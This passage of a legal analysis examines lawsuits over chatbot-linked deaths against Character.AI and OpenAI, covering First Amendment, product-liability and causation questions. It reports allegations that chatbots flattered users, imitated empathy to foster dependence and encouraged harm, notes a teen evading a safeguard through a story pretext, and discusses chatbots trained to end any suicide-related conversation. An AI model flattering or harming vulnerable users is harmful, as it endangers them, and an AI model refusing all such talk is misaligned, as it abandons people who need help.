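Calvert writes that the Court rejected the interactivity argument in *Brown*. The Court did reject it for video games, but Scalia's examples all involved choices among things that someone had already written. Readers can quarrel with a character in a novel, but the character never answers them. The case also concerned a ban on selling violent games to children, so California had to show that these games in general harm minors, and Scalia found its studies unconvincing. A family suing over one death has to prove harm from one set of conversations, which may be easier with a complete log.

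Other judges have read the First Amendment's protection of games broadly. An Illinois court rejected plaintiffs' claims that the online game *Roblox* had addicted its users, holding that "First Amendment protections do not disappear simply because expression is impactful" (quoted in Goldman, *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*).

A fixed work can also reach people through personalized recommendations. A family that sued Netflix over *13 Reasons Why* argued that the company's software had steered the series towards vulnerable children. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, a federal appeals court rejected the suit because the parents had filed too late and the siblings had no right to sue. The court therefore didn't decide whether the First Amendment protected Netflix.

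### What the judge decided in Garcia's case

Character Technologies relied partly on the Osbourne and *Dungeons & Dragons* cases when it asked the court to dismiss Garcia's suit. "The medium makes no difference," its lawyer wrote, according to Courthouse News' *Florida judge rules AI chatbots not protected by First Amendment* (2025). On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let all but one of the main claims proceed. She held that the company had to explain how chatbots were similar to songs and games, not just say that they were.

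A judge deciding such a motion must assume that the facts in the complaint are true, so Conway made no finding about whether the chatbot had contributed to Setzer's death. She also left several legal questions for later.

The judge wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbot's output was speech. That left the question open, although Courthouse News described the decision in its headline as a ruling against the company. She allowed the company to argue on behalf of its users, who have a First Amendment right to receive speech.

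Conway also had to decide whether Character.AI was a product. Under product liability law, an injured person can sometimes win compensation for a dangerous defect without proving that anyone was careless. Courts readily apply this law to ladders and cars but seldom to ideas. Conway held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims concerned defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". Possible defects included the lack of age checks and of ways to report problems.

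Goldman, a law professor, calls this distinction nonsensical. He argues that a company's design choices are a form of expression, and that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. His objection is strong for sycophancy, which shows up only in the words of the replies, but weaker for a missing age check, which a court can assess without reading any conversations. Goldman also argued that the government can't require age checks online. A month later, the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires them on pornographic websites, which weakens this argument, at least where a chatbot engages in sexual role-play with children.

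The distinction between design and content helps families who sue over chatbots, because much of what separates a chatbot from a book is arguably design. A court could call a chatbot defective because it remembers its user or doesn't alert parents, but neither claim would make sense for a novel.

On the question of duty, Conway held that the defendants had created a foreseeable risk by releasing the service and could control it. The judges in the Osbourne and *Dungeons & Dragons* cases had seen no foreseeable risk. Unlike Osbourne, Character Technologies could still change what a user would read the next day.

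Conway also let claims against Google proceed, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped build the underlying model. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she dismissed only the claim that the defendants intentionally inflicted emotional distress, because Garcia hadn't adequately alleged outrageous conduct.

FIRE, an American free-speech organization, wanted an appeals court to step in at once, warning in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that early rulings on a new medium can become the default for decades. But in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, before any jury had heard the evidence.

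### Whether the First Amendment protects a chatbot's replies

Garcia argued that a language model has no intentions, so its output lacks the intended message that speech requires. She cited a ruling in which the judges remarked that a supposedly talking cat had no right to free speech. The company's lawyers dismissed this as "three cursory sentences in a humorous footnote" that ignored listeners' rights, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

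The company had the stronger argument. If a government banned chatbots from criticizing it, people would lose access to criticism they wanted to read, even if no human had written it. Becca Branum of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, makes a similar argument in Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* (2025). Without protection, she says, officials could require chatbots to recognize only two genders.

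In a brief to Conway on behalf of its clients, TLPC, a technology law clinic at the University of Colorado, disputed that the chatbots' output was protected speech. It also said that it was too early to dismiss the case, because nobody had yet gathered evidence about how the service worked. Garcia's lawyer Matthew Bergman told Bloomberg Government that the output is "purely a process of statistical correlation" and doesn't communicate a person's thoughts. His argument is a reason to doubt that the chatbot has rights, but its readers could still have rights of their own.

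Even if an AI's output is speech, it may not be protected. Mary Anne Franks, a law professor, points out that the law can punish threats, incitement and, under state laws, telling someone to die by suicide. Michelle Carter went to jail over her messages to Conrad Roy, though they were plainly speech.

The best argument against liability is that it would also affect people outside the lawsuit. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh observes that *Romeo and Juliet* presents teenage suicide romantically, and he doesn't want juries deciding whether that was reasonable. FIRE's *The case for treating adults as adults* argues that lawsuits over chatbots would in effect put every adult user on suicide watch. The threat of litigation can make companies more cautious even when defendants win. The Los Angeles Times' *Judas Priest Verdict Offers Small Comfort to Music Industry* (1990) reports that after the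 verdict, the president of the organization behind the Grammy Awards said record companies were setting up panels to review lyrics.

This argument is much stronger for fixed works than for interactive ones. A playwright can't make *Romeo and Juliet* safer for one troubled boy without changing it for the whole audience. Croskey relied on this point when he refused to make artists restrict their work for the sake of "emotionally troubled individuals". A chatbot can discuss the play frankly with a student and urge someone in crisis to call his sister. Protecting one user doesn't have to limit what others can read, so it should matter whether a work addresses one person or a whole audience.

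A chatbot will sometimes mistake the student for the person in crisis, though. If a company faces a lawsuit over every bad reply, it may train its chatbot to end any conversation that mentions suicide, including those with people who won't talk to anyone else. Courts could reduce that danger by holding companies liable for harmful patterns they knew about and could have corrected, rather than for isolated sentences.

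FIRE's argument about suicide watch also concerns adults. Setzer and Adam Raine were minors, and American law has long allowed more restrictions to protect children, although *Brown* shows that there are limits.

### The cases against OpenAI

In the Raine case, OpenAI's main defences concern causation and misuse. Its lawyers argue that Adam was suicidal long before he used ChatGPT and that he broke the terms of use. OpenAI could still lose even if both claims are true.

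Courts generally hold careless defendants responsible for the injuries they cause even when the victim was unusually vulnerable. A driver who carelessly hits a cyclist with fragile bones, for example, still has to pay for the fractures. Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are therefore no excuse if ChatGPT made his death more likely and he would otherwise have lived. They are relevant mainly to whether he would have died even without ChatGPT.

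In California, misuse defeats a product claim completely only if it was too extraordinary to foresee. Lesser misuse may reduce the damages. A teenager who pretends to be writing a story to get past a safeguard isn't doing anything extraordinary. The station in the radio case likewise couldn't excuse itself by pointing to recklessness it should have expected.

OpenAI has also invoked Section 230, a 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The law seems a poor fit because ChatGPT writes its own replies, even though users influence them.

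The Superior Court of California's *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026) joined 12 cases together in February, including the Raines' case and the suit by Suzanne Adams's estate. The San Francisco judge left out a thirteenth because he lacked proof that its plaintiff had given proper notice. OpenAI supported joining the cases, while the Raines and the bank that represents Adams's estate opposed it. The order paused the cases until another judge took over and did not decide anything about ChatGPT itself.

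The families who asked to join the cases say ChatGPT's design was defective because it stored intimate details, imitated human empathy, flattered users, kept conversations going and was available at any hour. These features make a chatbot different from a book, so suing over them may help the families avoid the precedents about songs and games. But it also makes causation harder to prove, because they have to show that the features led to the deaths, and showing that particular replies were harmful may not be enough.

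The widow of a man who died in the Florida State University shooting has told a federal court that the First Amendment doesn't protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The *Hit Man* ruling helps her only in part. Luttig held that speech that helps a criminal can lose First Amendment protection, but Paladin had conceded that it meant to help. OpenAI says that ChatGPT gave factual answers and didn't encourage anything illegal. If the court requires intent, she will probably lose on this point. If it instead asks whether OpenAI created a foreseeable and unreasonable risk, as in the radio case, what the accused man had told ChatGPT beforehand will matter much more.

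In the radio case, Mosk distinguished creating a risk from failing to rescue someone from it. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, the claim that OpenAI should have warned the police is about a failure to rescue. People generally have no legal duty to rescue others unless they have a special relationship with someone involved. A year after the radio case, the same court held that a psychotherapist's relationship with a patient can create a duty to protect a person the patient threatens. Survivors may need to show a similar relationship. They wouldn't need to for a claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attacker, because that claim would be about creating a risk.

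Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia took another approach when they sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Florida had filed a similar suit in June. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of telling the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they weren't. The states also accuse it of using sycophancy and imitated emotion to make people dependent, and of collecting children's data without proper consent.

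A state may be able to win a false-advertising case without proving that ChatGPT caused anyone's death. The First Amendment is also less of an obstacle, because it doesn't protect misleading advertisements. But such a case would do little to show whether chatbots are more dangerous than books, because a publisher that falsely advertised a novel as safe for troubled teenagers could face the same accusation.

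### What the rulings decided about causation

| Case | Main grounds for the ruling | Did the court decide whether the words contributed to the harm? |
|---|---|---|
| *Weirum* (radio contest) | Duty of care | Yes, a jury found that they did |
| *McCollum* (Osbourne) | Free speech, duty, intent | No |
| Judas Priest | Intent, causation | Yes, the families hadn't proved it |
| *Watters* (*Dungeons & Dragons*) | Foreseeability, intervening act | Only in the legal sense |
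| *Rice* (*Hit Man*) | Free speech | No |
| *Wilson* (*Mortal Kombat*) | Free speech, product status | No |
| *Garcia* (Character.AI) | Whether the claims could proceed | No |

These cases therefore do not amount to a series of findings that songs and games are harmless. In *Watters*, the judges called the suicide an intervening act, which is a judgement about where legal responsibility stops. They did not need to decide whether the boy would have lived without the game.

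The standard of proof also makes it hard to show that a fixed work caused a death. In a civil case, the plaintiff has to show that the work more likely than not caused it. Some American courts have held that statistics alone can prove causation only if the exposure at least doubled the risk, because only then would it account for at least half of the cases among people exposed. The estimates for news reports and fiction fall far short of a doubling, so a family would need other evidence about the person who died. In a chatbot case, chat logs could provide such evidence, but a jury would still have to judge what the person would have done without the chatbot.

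When a case settles, the court decides none of this. Suppose a company thinks it has a 90% chance of winning a trial, but would have to pay $50 million if it lost and $5 million in legal costs either way. Its expected cost of going to trial is $10 million (10% of $50 million, plus $5 million), so it has good reason to settle for $8 million even though it expects to win. It may also want to keep its internal emails out of court. A family may accept because a trial would take years and make them relive the death.

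Paladin settled before a jury could decide whether *Hit Man* had contributed to the murders. Garcia's case also settled before trial, and the settlement doesn't establish whether the chatbot contributed to Setzer's death. Other courts remain free to decide whether a chatbot's replies are speech and whether the app is a product.
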